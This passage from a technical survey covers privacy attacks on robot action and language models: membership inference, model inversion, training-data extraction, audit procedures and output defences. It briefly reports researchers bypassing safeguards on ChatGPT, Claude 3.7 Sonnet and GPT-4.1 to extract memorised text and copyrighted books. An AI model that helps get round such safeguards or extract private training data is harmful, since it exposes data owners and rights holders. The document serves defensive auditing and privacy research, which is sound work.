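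In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 130 recordings of a real arm moving a cup, 30 of which taught it to release the cup in the wrong place. They trained ACT, a smaller model that predicts chunks by regression, on all 130. A test based on the training loss, which for ACT is an absolute error in the commands, separated the 30 recordings from unseen ones with an AUC of 1.000. On models retrained without the 30, the same test had an average AUC of 0.639.

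The second figure, 0.639, should ideally have been 0.5. The researchers shuffled the member and non-member labels and found that, with so few recordings, anything from 0.24 to 0.76 could occur by chance. An auditor who assumed that a model not trained on the recordings would score exactly 0.5 would have mistaken 0.639 for weak evidence of training.

These results come from models trained to imitate recorded commands, and a small controller trained by reinforcement learning may behave differently. *TrajDeleter* (2024) reports that, for agents trained by reinforcement learning on fixed recordings, the loss hardly differed between recordings the agent had and hadn't trained on, so the researchers had to develop a different test.

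### Why language models give less away

Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, among billions of other passages. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to measure how well the best available test, LiRA, could do. LiRA compares a record's loss on the target model with its loss on reference models, some trained with that record and some without it. Even with 128 reference models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target was trained once on each text and the amount of text followed the usual rule for a model of its size. The AUC reached 0.753 after a single pass for one model trained on less text than that rule prescribes. In a separate run, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

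In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a better controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model whose developer published the training data and its order. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into a late stage of training. The control was the developer's own run, which used the same data without the insertions.

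For new documents inserted once into the training data, tests that used only the target model had AUCs between about 0.52 and 0.57 and identified at most 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Comparing each document's likelihood under the target model with its likelihood under the twin, which a real outsider would not have, raised the AUC to 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of members at the same false positive rate.

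On scientific papers, the share of training examples detected at a 1% false positive rate rose with repetition, from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. Each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase is large.

Fine-tuned language models are a fairer comparison for the robot results. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on eleven text datasets and compared each model's loss on short runs of tokens with the loss of a reference model, usually the original base model, on the same tokens. Each run counted as a vote for or against the text having been in the training data. The average AUC was 0.839, and the test identified 14.6% of training examples at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method.

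Fine-tuning therefore accounts for part of the difference between language models and action models, but probably not all of it. The action-error test found 70% of single steps on OpenVLA without any probabilities or reference model. A recorded command is a short list of numbers, so anyone can measure how far the model's answer is from it, which is harder for a question that has many good answers in different words. Separating this effect from repetition would take a controlled comparison, because OpenVLA may have been trained on each moment a hundred times, while Chen and colleagues describe three passes over 10,000 texts in one of their experiments.

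For planner models, the language-model results are a better guide than tests of whether a particular image was in the training data, even though the image results look stronger. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.815 on GPT-4, but the non-members in its image sets were newer photographs or AI-generated pictures. A test might separate those from the members by these differences rather than by detecting which images the model was trained on.

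### What the robot results leave open

Peng and colleagues studied fine-tuned models because training a large action model from scratch is too expensive. A shared model trained on 10,000 hours of recordings may have been trained on each one only a few times, so it could reveal much less about whether a particular recording was in its training data. A customer's private version, fine-tuned for many passes on its own recordings, is closer to the models they tested. The provider should therefore give only that customer access to the private version, unless it has tested the version for this leak.

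An attacker also needs the candidate recording, and the most reliable test requires its commands as well. The attacker learns that the recording was used in training. That can be sensitive, for instance if the training set contains only recordings from patients' homes, or if it confirms that a factory supplied data to a particular developer.

Some personal information can leak without a recording or a membership test. Gong and colleagues describe robots fine-tuned to one person's preferences, such as where that person wants things put away. Anyone who can run such a model can see those preferences in its behaviour.

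### How often a flag is right

When few of the candidate records are members, most of a test's flags can be wrong even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose a test finds 70% of members at a 1% false positive rate, and a tester runs it on 10,000 records, of which 100 are members. The test flags 70 of the members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 70 of its 169 flags (41%) are correct.

The general formula, which Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, use in their evaluation, is

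share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of candidates that are members, t is the share of members found and f is the false-positive rate. The table applies it to OpenVLA's action-error results for single steps.

| Share of candidates that are members | 70% found, 1% false positives | 58% found, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 89% | 98% |
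| 1% | 41% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 37% |

A stricter threshold finds fewer members, but it makes each flag far more convincing when members are rare. Researchers usually test equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. A factory that uploaded recordings to the developer it now suspects might reasonably start near that row. The rows near the bottom probably apply to someone who checks thousands of internet videos against a robot model.

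Language models do much worse. Using the twin and a 1% false-positive rate, Banaei and colleagues calculated that 17% of flagged candidates would be in the training data if 5% of all candidates were, and less than 1% if 0.2% were.

The tester also has to know the false-positive rate, and a threshold chosen on one model may not give the same rate on another. Jebreel and Sánchez trained substitute models and used them to choose a threshold that should have wrongly flagged 0.001% of non-members. When they applied it to image classifiers trained to avoid overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. When one candidate in a hundred was a member, only about 67% of flags were correct on average. When they instead set the threshold using the target's own members and non-members, as many earlier studies had done, there were no false flags. An outsider can't set the threshold this way, because it requires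 already knowing which examples are members.

In the worked example, if a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate actually gave 3%, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 41% to 19%.

### Running the test as an audit

A provider can measure its own leak under better conditions than an attacker, since it knows which recordings it used. The most important step comes before training. The provider should pair similar recordings from the same site, robot, operator and task, then choose one of each pair at random to hold back. After training, it can:

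1. Send both groups through the API exactly as a customer would, with the original instructions. If the model uses flow matching, average the error over several answers to the same query.
2. Compute the action error for single steps and whole demonstrations, and smoothness and curvature as well. Add likelihood if customers can obtain it.
3. Report the share of members found at 1% false positives alongside the AUC. To measure anything at 0.1%, it needs several thousand non-members, and they should come from many different recordings.
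4. Run the same scores on a model that saw neither group.

The last step guards against mistaking other differences between the two groups of recordings for memorization. Suppose the training recordings date from spring and the non-members from autumn, after the factory replaced its cameras. The model may do worse on the autumn images because they look different. The test would then separate the groups very well, even if the model had retained nothing about individual recordings.

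This mistake has affected much of the published work on text and images. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that methods with no access to the target model can separate members from non-members in common test sets, often by detecting which records were newer. It also points out that two groups can look the same on average and still differ in their most unusual records, which matter most at a low false-positive rate.

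A provider can check for such differences by training a small classifier on simple features of the recordings, such as brightness or speed of movement. If the classifier can distinguish members from non-members without querying the action model, the comparison is unsound. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied this kind of check to published text and image test sets and found severe differences in most of them.

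*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the other control, a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. Any success on the blind model must come from differences between the groups, so only the additional success on the target is evidence of training. In the OpenVLA experiment, the model before fine-tuning served as this control. The AUC of 0.505 on that model is good evidence that the two halves of that LIBERO set were comparable.

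Training on similar recordings can improve a model's fit to recordings it never saw. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on scientific papers made unseen papers more likely under the new model, and this shift was larger than the extra effect of including a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A model fine-tuned on recordings from one kitchen will probably also do better on a new recording from that kitchen, so the non-members used for comparison have to come from there too.

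The provider can get a warning during training, with less computation than a full audit, by dividing the average loss on held-back recordings by the average loss on training recordings. Jebreel and Sánchez found that this ratio closely tracked LiRA's success. For one image classifier, better training practice reduced the ratio from 71 to 1.9, and the share of training images that LiRA identified at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. A high ratio is a reason to run the full audit before release, but the audit is still needed when the ratio is low, because nobody has shown what level is safe for an action model.

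### Use by data owners

Data owners have legitimate reasons to run a membership test, such as checking whether recordings they uploaded for private fine-tuning were also used to train the shared model.

It is hard to show that a high score on a membership inference test means the model trained on a recording. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that a credible accusation needs a known false-positive rate, which depends on how the recording would have scored if the model had never trained on it. The recording's owner can't observe that, and recordings collected later are a poor substitute.

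An owner who plans ahead can avoid the problem by using a coin toss, as Banaei and colleagues did. For each task, the owner records two similar attempts, tosses a coin to choose which one to give the developer, and keeps the other secret. If the developer trained on neither, each delivered recording has an even chance of scoring higher than its partner. With ten pairs, the delivered recording would then score higher in at least nine only about 1% of the time. The owner should fix the test and the number of pairs beforehand, because trying many scores and reporting the best would raise the chance of a false accusation.

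Testing a collection is also more powerful than testing a single record. Banaei and colleagues estimated that a tester with the ideal twin model would need 13 matched pairs to detect training on a collection of documents 80% of the time, at a 5% false-positive rate. A tester comparing against an earlier published version of the model would need 87 pairs. These estimates come from one language model and may be quite different for robots, but a customer with dozens of recordings should test them together.

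A membership test can also help check whether a developer has honoured a request to delete data. Li, Zhang and colleagues edited the cup-moving ACT model to stop it repeating the 30 bad demonstrations. The arm then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 20 of 20 for a model retrained without them, but the membership test still had an AUC of 1.000. Another method deliberately worsened the model's predictions on the 30 recordings and brought the AUC down to the level of retrained models. At one setting, however, the model's loss on those recordings was about 1.6 times that of the retrained models, a sign that the model had been edited. The auditor therefore has to compare the size of the errors as well as their ranking. Even a model that passes both checks could retain some trace of the recordings.

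## Testing whether training data can be reconstructed

Model inversion tries to reconstruct training recordings, whereas a membership test can only be run on recordings the attacker already has. One production language model has returned whole books almost word for word. Attacks on image classifiers usually produce a recognisable face rather than a particular photograph, and the best ones require the model's weights. There is much less evidence on action models, but it suggests that their training movements are easier to recover than their training images.

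### Searching for an input that fits the answer

The warfarin attack that Fredrikson and colleagues described in 2014 only had to search a handful of possibilities. The attacker knew a patient's dose and most of the model's inputs, such as age and height, but not the genetic marker. Suppose the marker has three variants, for which the model recommends 48, 36 and 25 milligrams a week. If the patient takes 35, the second variant fits best. The attacker also considers how common each variant is, so a rare one must fit the dose better to be chosen.

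Nobody can try every possible photograph. For face recognition, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart therefore improved a single image step by step in 2015. Let p_y(x) be the model's confidence that image x shows person y. The attack starts from some image and changes its pixels to reduce

L = −log p_y(x).

As the confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, L falls from 2.3 to about 0.1. The usual version of the attack uses the model's gradients to work out how to change every pixel at once, so it needs the weights.

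An outsider with black-box access can estimate the gradients from confidence scores by changing one pixel value slightly and checking whether the score rises. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so measuring each slope separately takes 150,529 queries for a single step, or about 42 hours at one query per second. Changing many pixels at random in each query takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate.

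If the API returns only the winning label, a small change to the input usually does not change the output. Kahla and colleagues showed in 2022 that inversion can still work. Their method tries many variations of a candidate image and moves the candidate away from those that receive a different label, on the assumption that an image far from the decision boundary is more typical of the person. Hiding confidence scores therefore slows inversion but does not rule it out.

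A search over raw pixels often ends in noise. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used the 2015 method to make images that looked like random noise, although a separate classifier assigned them to the intended class with confidence above 0.9. Later attacks avoid this with a generator G, a network trained on public pictures to turn a short list of random numbers z into a realistic face. The attacker then searches for the z that minimises −log p_y(G(z)), and every candidate looks like a face. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, note that a generator can even make a black-box attack outperform an equivalent one with full access.

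The generator makes success harder to judge, because some of the detail in a reconstruction may come from the public pictures. Wen and colleagues tested this by giving the attacks a different set of public faces. The attacks that used generators became only moderately worse, so they were also getting information from the target model.

In another test, the researchers put a black square in the corner of some training images. Two attacks with access to the weights reproduced the square clearly. A black-box attack, which trains a second network to turn the model's outputs back into images, never reproduced it, even though the researchers had given it examples with the square. The second network seems to have learned what faces look like in general.

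### A typical face or a training photograph

A classifier trained on 50 photographs of one person learns what the photographs have in common. An attack that searches for an image the classifier labels with that person's name will tend to produce a face with those common features. The image can violate the person's privacy even though it may not match any training photograph.

To tell the two apart, Wen and colleagues require an attack to produce as many records as the training set contains, and don't let the attacker use the training set to choose the best ones. They match each reconstruction to the most similar training record and report two numbers. Distance is the average difference within these pairs, and

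coverage = different training records matched / all training records.

If 100 reconstructions all resemble the same one of 100 training photographs, the distance is small but the coverage is only 1%.

Coverage alone can also mislead, because even a useless image has a nearest neighbour. On a classifier trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs, the 2015 method had a coverage of 55% by one measure, but its images had an average similarity to their matches of 0.023, on a scale where identical images score 1. One of the best attacks with a generator had a coverage of 14 to 19%, depending on the measure, and the black-box attack had about 8%. None of the ten attacks in the study reconstructed a training set exactly.

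Models trained on fewer images revealed more about those images. Wen and colleagues measured memorisation as the drop in a model's chance of classifying a photograph correctly when they left that photograph out of training. The average drop was 1.000 with 1,000 training images and 0.301 with 20,000. They then reconstructed the same 1,000 celebrity photographs from models trained on six sets of different sizes, and asked GPT-4o which reconstruction looked most like the original. For one attack, reconstructions from the model trained on the smallest set received most of GPT-4o's votes for 325 photographs, and those from the model trained on the largest set did so for 68. An even split would have given each set about 167.

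Pre-training further increased the leak of training data. The researchers trained one model on other pictures before fine-tuning it on the 1,000 photographs, and trained another from scratch. GPT-4o rated the pre-trained model's reconstructions better in 989 of 1,000 cases. Fine-tuned action models also start from a large general model, but the models in this test were face classifiers with a label for each person, so the result is only a reason to test fine-tuned robot models first.

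### Inversion resistance and adversarial robustness

A provider that tests a model with a weak attack can wrongly conclude that the model is private. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, repeated a standard attack with a different loss and ten times the step size. Against one defence on a set of face images, the share of reconstructions in which a separate classifier recognised the intended person rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Across the defended and undefended models tested on that set, the changes multiplied this share by 1.16 to 6.59.

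The measured success rate also depends on which classifier judges the reconstructions. For one model, the usual classifier matched 43.0% of the images to the intended person, while one trained to resist deliberately misleading changes matched 90.1% of the same images.

These results are relevant to a trade-off between privacy and adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to give the right answer despite small, deliberate changes to its input. A robust classifier must rely on features that survive such changes, such as the shape of a face. People can see these features, and an attack can reconstruct them. A less robust classifier may rely on faint patterns that mean nothing to a person, so reconstructions from it reveal less.

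Earlier research had found that accuracy on ordinary and altered images closely predicted the leak for three defences, with a fit of 0.952, where 1 is perfect. The same formula had a fit of only 0.317 across a wider range of models, so some defences seemed to escape the trade-off. When Smith and colleagues used the stronger attacks and the more robust judge with the same formula, the fit rose to 0.740, which means that weak testing accounted for much of the apparent escape.

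All of these attacks used the weights of image classifiers. Nobody has shown that training a robot control model to ignore a misleading sticker on a cup makes its training scenes easier to reconstruct through an API. A robotics company has good reason to do this training, and it can check for that effect by running the same inversion test before and after.

### Verbatim recovery from language models

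A language model can output an actual training record, because it is trained on text and produces text. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) treats this as a separate problem from inversion because the attacker samples memorised text instead of working backwards from an answer, but the harm to a provider is the same or worse.

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2. In the test that later became standard, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, prompt the model with the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Chat models rarely continue text this way, so for a while they appeared safer. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and recovered passages of at least 50 tokens.

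Researchers have since extracted larger amounts of text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model only the opening of a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue. Like ordinary customers, they could see the output text but not the log-probabilities. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered in one run per model.

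| Model | Share of the book recovered | Safeguards bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking. It also shows an extreme case, because they chose mostly books that an open model was known to have memorised. Even so, most of their attempts recovered 10% or less of a book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright.

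Ahmed and colleagues counted only long matches, so a famous phrase or a common sentence did not add to the total. Their program joined matching passages separated by no more than two words and discarded any shorter than 20 words. It then joined passages up to ten words apart and kept only those with at least 100 matching words. If 12,000 words of an 80,000-word book remain, the recovered share is 15%.

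These figures don't apply to the newer models the developers have since released. Ahmed and colleagues reported their results to the companies on 9 September 2025 and found three months later that the method still worked on some of the systems.

How often a text is repeated in the training data explains much of why models reproduce some texts more than others. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that Comma, an open language model, reproduced the next 50 tokens of a passage in 0.9% of attempts when the passage occurred once in its training data. The rate was 48.5% for passages that occurred at least ten times, although that group had only 26 prompts. Model size also matters. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that the rate of verbatim extraction from *The Great Gatsby* was 1.21% for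 the smallest Llama 2 model and 20.91% for the largest.

Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text from its earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public API and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that the model had memorised. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a similar effect with copyrighted books. If action models behave the same way, which nobody has tested, a customer who fine-tunes the shared model could make another customer's recordings easier to recover.

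The language-model results apply fairly directly to a planner model. The text that is easiest to reconstruct is probably the text repeated most often in the training data. Robot datasets often attach the same instruction to every demonstration of a task, so an instruction that names a factory's parts could appear dozens of times even if the factory wrote it once.

### When matching text is evidence of memorisation

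A model can also produce a training passage because the passage is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model correctly predicted the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen. So roughly a quarter of the apparent recoveries were not evidence of memorisation.

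Some methods of eliciting text can make a model produce almost any sentence, whether or not it was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues used one such method to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then used the same method to make it produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

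Their remedy is to score each suspected training record against N similar records that the model can't have seen:

p = (1 + number of unseen records that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If the suspected record ranks above all 99 unseen records, the p-value is 1/100. A tester who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can then claim that the model memorised the record. With fewer than 99 unseen records, no result could support that claim at the 1% level.

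An attacker may be unable to extract a record that a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token book passage as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B if the model gave it a probability above a threshold, which they set using comparable books outside its training data. These thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would count as memorised, but an outsider would need about 10²⁰ attempts to see it. The researchers therefore call a record extractable only if it exceeds the threshold and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries.

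### Why commands reveal little about the scene

An outsider who wanted to invert an action model would look for an observation o that makes the model return a particular chunk A:

minimise ‖f(o, ℓ) − A‖.

The first obstacle is choosing the target output, A. A face classifier has a label for each person, so the attacker can target one of them. An action model has no such list and returns no score for how familiar a scene is. If a model uses action tokens and its API returns the necessary probabilities, the attacker could score a given action chunk, but would still have to know which chunk to test.

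A greater obstacle is that many scenes lead to the same movement. An arm may reach forward and close its gripper in the same way for a mug in a kitchen and a bracket in a factory. For the example arm, the model returns a chunk of 350 numbers, while one 224 × 224 image contains 150,528. If the model responds smoothly, the pixels of any image can be changed slightly in at least 150,178 independent ways with almost no effect on the chunk. A generator could produce a realistic scene that fits the chunk, but which scene it produced would depend mainly on its own training data.

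The closest successful attacks used the model's weights. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs private training images from models that take images and return text. Human judges put its accuracy at 61.21%. The attack relies on the gradient for each output token, which an API doesn't provide. An outsider could try it on a copy of the model instead. But Wen and colleagues found that their stronger attacks worked less well on copies of image classifiers than on the originals, and that the gap grew for harder tasks.

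*Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (2023) describes how to reconstruct a robot's images, states and actions from the gradients computed during training. A provider that runs all the training on its own servers doesn't expose the gradients, but one that lets robots train locally and send them back should protect them as carefully as the recordings.

We found no published case of anyone reconstructing a private scene from a VLA model through black-box access. This is only mildly reassuring, because few researchers seem to have tried. Peng and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that work on attacks against VLA models had largely overlooked privacy.

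### How closely action models follow their demonstrations

Movements differ from other training data because the API returns them directly. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) tested how well a robot could perform by looking up old recordings. They stored about 137,000 moments from 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, each with the commands that followed. At each new moment, their program found the most similar stored ones and averaged their commands, a method called k nearest neighbours (kNN).

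The lookup succeeded in 91.7% of trials without training a control model. π0.5 succeeded in 97.7%, π0-FAST in 90.6% and π0 in 71.9%, although some of the public models the researchers used performed below their published results. The lookup's success rate fell to 78.6% when it copied only the most similar demonstration, and to 77.4% when it had only a tenth of the demonstrations.

The lookup's high success shows that reusing old movements works well on LIBERO, but not that a VLA model stores them, since the lookup had all the demonstrations in its memory. Grachev and colleagues therefore also compared eight VLA models' commands with the recordings. For each chunk a model produced while performing a task, they measured the distance to the closest training chunk for the same task. For all eight models, the typical squared distance was smaller than for demonstrations held back from the lookup,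 at 0.62 to 0.99 times the size.

A model might reproduce individual recordings, or it might learn the average way of doing a task, which will usually be close to at least one of some 40 recordings. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The lookup worked better when it averaged several demonstrations, so averaging could account for much of the closeness.

Other studies found clearer signs of memorisation. Grachev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by He and colleagues, in which a smaller kind of robot model often generated chunks close to its training trajectories. They also cite tests in which some VLA models kept performing a memorised movement after researchers changed the objects or the instruction.

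These results suggest that action sequences are easier to recover than images. An outsider who sets up a similar scene and gives the right instruction may get commands close to a recorded demonstration without any search. That reveals little if the task is common, such as picking up a bowl. It would matter more for an unusual assembly step, but the outsider would first need the parts, or convincing pictures of them, to set up the scene. LIBERO also has many similar demonstrations of each task, so a model trained on more varied recordings may follow its training data less closely.

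### Inferring a floor plan from a navigation policy

A policy can also reveal the layout of the place where it was trained. If a robot always turns left at a certain point when the direct route lies straight ahead, there is probably an obstacle in the way. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Li and Wang (2019) used such clues to infer floor plans from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The policies controlled a simulated robot that used a laser distance sensor to move around a simple grid.

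Pan and colleagues proposed two ways to infer the environment a policy was trained in. One uses a genetic algorithm, which generates possible environments, keeps those that best explain the policy and varies them to find better ones. The other trains new policies in a set of candidate environments and uses them to work out which one the target policy was trained in. For one type of policy, they recovered an average of 95.83% of the floor plan.

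A grid has far fewer possible layouts than a real building, and each of these policies had learned only one layout. A general action model trained in thousands of rooms has no single floor plan to reveal. The risk is greater for a navigation controller that a customer has adapted to one warehouse or home. As with membership inference, the provider should test the adapted controller before giving anyone else access to it.

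### Running a reconstruction audit

Shumaker and colleagues built an automatic audit for image classifiers. It reconstructs several images for each class, then measures four things as percentages:

- how often a separate classifier recognises the intended class in the images
- how often a text description of an image leads to the right class name
- how often a vision-language model picks the right name from a list
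- how well a model trained further on the reconstructions classifies the original training data

The audit averages the four scores and rates the result as low risk below 55%, medium risk up to 65% and high risk above that. In one comparison, an older type of network was rated high risk, and two newer types were rated medium and low. Making 100 reconstructions of each class instead of ten hardly changed the scores.

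Averaging the four scores is a convenient way to compare classifiers, but a provider of robot models shouldn't adopt the audit's risk thresholds. Scores of 90, 90, 30 and 30 average 60, which counts as medium risk in the audit even if the two scores of 90 reflect exposure of exactly what the customer wanted to hide. None of the four scores measures whether a reconstruction matches an individual record.

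For an action model, the provider can adapt the matched pairs from the membership audit:

1. **Decide what would count as a leak.** A camera image, an assembly sequence and a floor plan need separate tests. Set the required similarity before looking at any results.
2. **Plant something to find.** In a test copy of the model, put a distinctive object in some training scenes and a small, harmless detour in some movements. Make equally distinctive recordings and leave them out of training.
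3. **Attack with a customer's access, then with the weights.** Use only what the API returns in the first round. In the second, vary the loss and the step size, as Smith and colleagues did, before concluding that the model is safe.
4. **Test movements from new starting scenes.** Let the model perform each task in simulation and compare the result with both the training recordings and those held back. Use the formula for p above, with closeness to a recording as the score.
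5. **Repeat the attacks after fine-tuning.** Adapt the model through the service as a customer would, then look for recordings from before the fine-tuning.
6. **Report distance, coverage and the number of queries together.** A single good reconstruction after ten million queries is a different risk from one that appears in the first hundred.

If the model has memorised none of the 200 recordings tested, a 1% false-positive rate will still produce about two false claims. The provider should therefore repeat the test on any recording it flags as memorised, using new starting scenes and new held-back recordings.

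Several results can look like a successful reconstruction when the model has revealed little or nothing:

| Apparent success | Another explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The target model assigns the image to the right class | The image is noise that happens to score highly | Ask people and more than one independent classifier |
| The scene looks realistic | The generator supplied the details | Change the generator's training data and look for the planted object |
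| Many images closely match training records | They all match the same few records | Calculate coverage |
| The best images match very well | The tester used the originals to select them | Choose the images before comparing them with the originals |
| The model returns the whole record | The tester's input already contained most of it | Give the same help with records the model never saw |

The first explanation also affects some published results. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts a reconstructed image as a member of the training data if the target model puts it in the intended class. The noise images could also meet this criterion.

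With robots, testers are most likely to mistake an ordinary movement for reconstructed training data. If the model lifts a cup along a path within a centimetre of a training recording, but the path is also within a centimetre of most recordings left out of training, the model has probably learned how people lift cups rather than memorised that recording. A detour deliberately added to a training recording is much better evidence, provided that the model repeats it in a new scene and doesn't produce the detours added to recordings left out of training.

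## Reducing what the outputs give away

Most changes that make an action model reveal less also make the robot worse at its task, so a provider has to measure both effects. Withholding log-probabilities leaves the robot's performance unchanged, but it doesn't stop tests that use only the motor commands. Noise and coarse rounding hide more, but they quickly ruin the movement. Training with differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single demonstration. The clearest measurements of how much it worsens control come from small simulated tasks with far more recordings than most robot customers have.

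### Withholding log-probabilities

A robot needs motor commands, not the probabilities behind them, so a provider whose model generates action tokens can withhold log-probabilities with little downside. A customer who used them to judge the model's confidence does lose that information. Withholding them makes it more expensive to recover the model's last layer. OpenAI's and Google's API changes had the same effect.

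Withholding probabilities protects the training data of some models more than others. On π0-FAST, Peng and colleagues identified 95% of single training steps with a likelihood test at a 0.1% false positive rate, and 29% with action error, which needs no probabilities. On OpenVLA, action error was the stronger test, so withholding probabilities would add little protection.

It also does little to hide whole demonstrations. On π0-FAST, a threshold on action error alone identified about 97% of the training demonstrations and flagged none of the 100 non-members.

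### Five changes tested on OpenVLA

Peng and colleagues also tried five ways of making OpenVLA's outputs less exact, using a model they had already fine-tuned on one LIBERO set. Two change the commands directly, one by adding random noise and the other by rounding to a coarse grid, but leave the gripper command unchanged. A third randomly crops the camera image, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise to the pixels.

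The other two make the model itself behave randomly. Random decoding draws each action token according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the model to zero. Developers normally use it only in training, but here it stayed on while the model controlled the robot.

| Change | Settings tried | AUC of the action-error test | Task success |
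|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.92 | About 70% |
| Dropout | 10%, 20% or 40% of values | 0.72 at the best setting | 67.2% |
| Random decoding | Three temperatures, from 1.1 to 3 | 0.85 | 72–74% |
| Noise on commands | Standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 | Lower | Fell sharply |
| Rounding of commands | Steps of 0.5, 1 or 2 | Lower | Fell sharply |
| Altered images | Light, medium or strong | Lower when stronger | Could collapse |

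Dropout gave the best trade-off, lowering AUC substantially and task success by about three points, but higher dropout rates did more harm. Random decoding doesn't seem to have reduced task success, and its slightly higher success rate may be chance. But an AUC of 0.85 is still a substantial leak. π0.5 already draws fresh noise for every answer, and the action-error test still had an AUC of 0.93 on it, so randomness alone gives little protection.

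The rounding was very coarse. If commands run from −1 to 1, a common scale, steps of 0.5 leave only five possible values. Finer rounding should harm the movement less, but it would also hide less, so a provider would have to test whether any setting hides enough without harming the movement too much.

These AUCs are for single steps, and a tester with a whole demonstration can combine many of them. Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that n steps give independent evidence. Averaging them changes the AUC to

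Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With an AUC of 0.72 and only ten independent steps, the result is about 0.97. Neighbouring steps are not independent, but a demonstration may have 150 of them, so a provider that relies on dropout should test whole demonstrations before it trusts the lower figure.

### Why control suffers more than classification

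An image classification service can often reveal less by altering numbers that its customers don't use. If its model gives a photograph a 91% chance of showing a cat, the service can report 70% and still return "cat". *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a study of stealing image classifiers, points out that this defence isn't available when a service returns only labels, because changing a label makes the answer wrong. Altering motor commands causes a similar problem, since the robot uses every number it receives.

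Small errors also have physical consequences. If an arm reaches 80 centimetres from its shoulder, an error of 0.01 radians at that joint moves the gripper by eight millimetres, enough to miss a narrow handle. When each command is a change from the current position, the errors add up. After 50 commands with independent noise, the typical error in position is about seven times (√50) the error in one command.

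The closest comparison outside robotics may be an encoder, a model that returns a long list of numbers describing an image. In a simple test, *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) found that adding noise to the outputs reduced the performance of a stolen encoder by up to 10% and reduced performance for legitimate users by 1 to 2%. The attacker in that test did not try to adapt to the noise.

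### How averaging removes noise

Independent noise shrinks when someone averages it. If the noise in one answer has a standard deviation of s, the average of n answers to the same query has a standard deviation of

s / √n.

An attacker can reduce noise of two degrees to 0.2 degrees by averaging the answers to 100 repeated queries, which take the example arm less than two minutes. An honest customer can't do this while the robot is moving, because the robot has to act on each answer as it arrives. The noise therefore harms the customer more than it hinders a patient attacker.

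An attacker may not need to repeat queries to remove noise, because a surrogate trained with a squared-error loss learns the average answer for similar inputs. Noise that averages zero cancels out as the training set grows. Dropout and random decoding are harder to undo exactly, because their average can differ from the model's usual answer, but averaging still removes much of the randomness. Peng and colleagues report no test in which the attacker averaged repeated answers.

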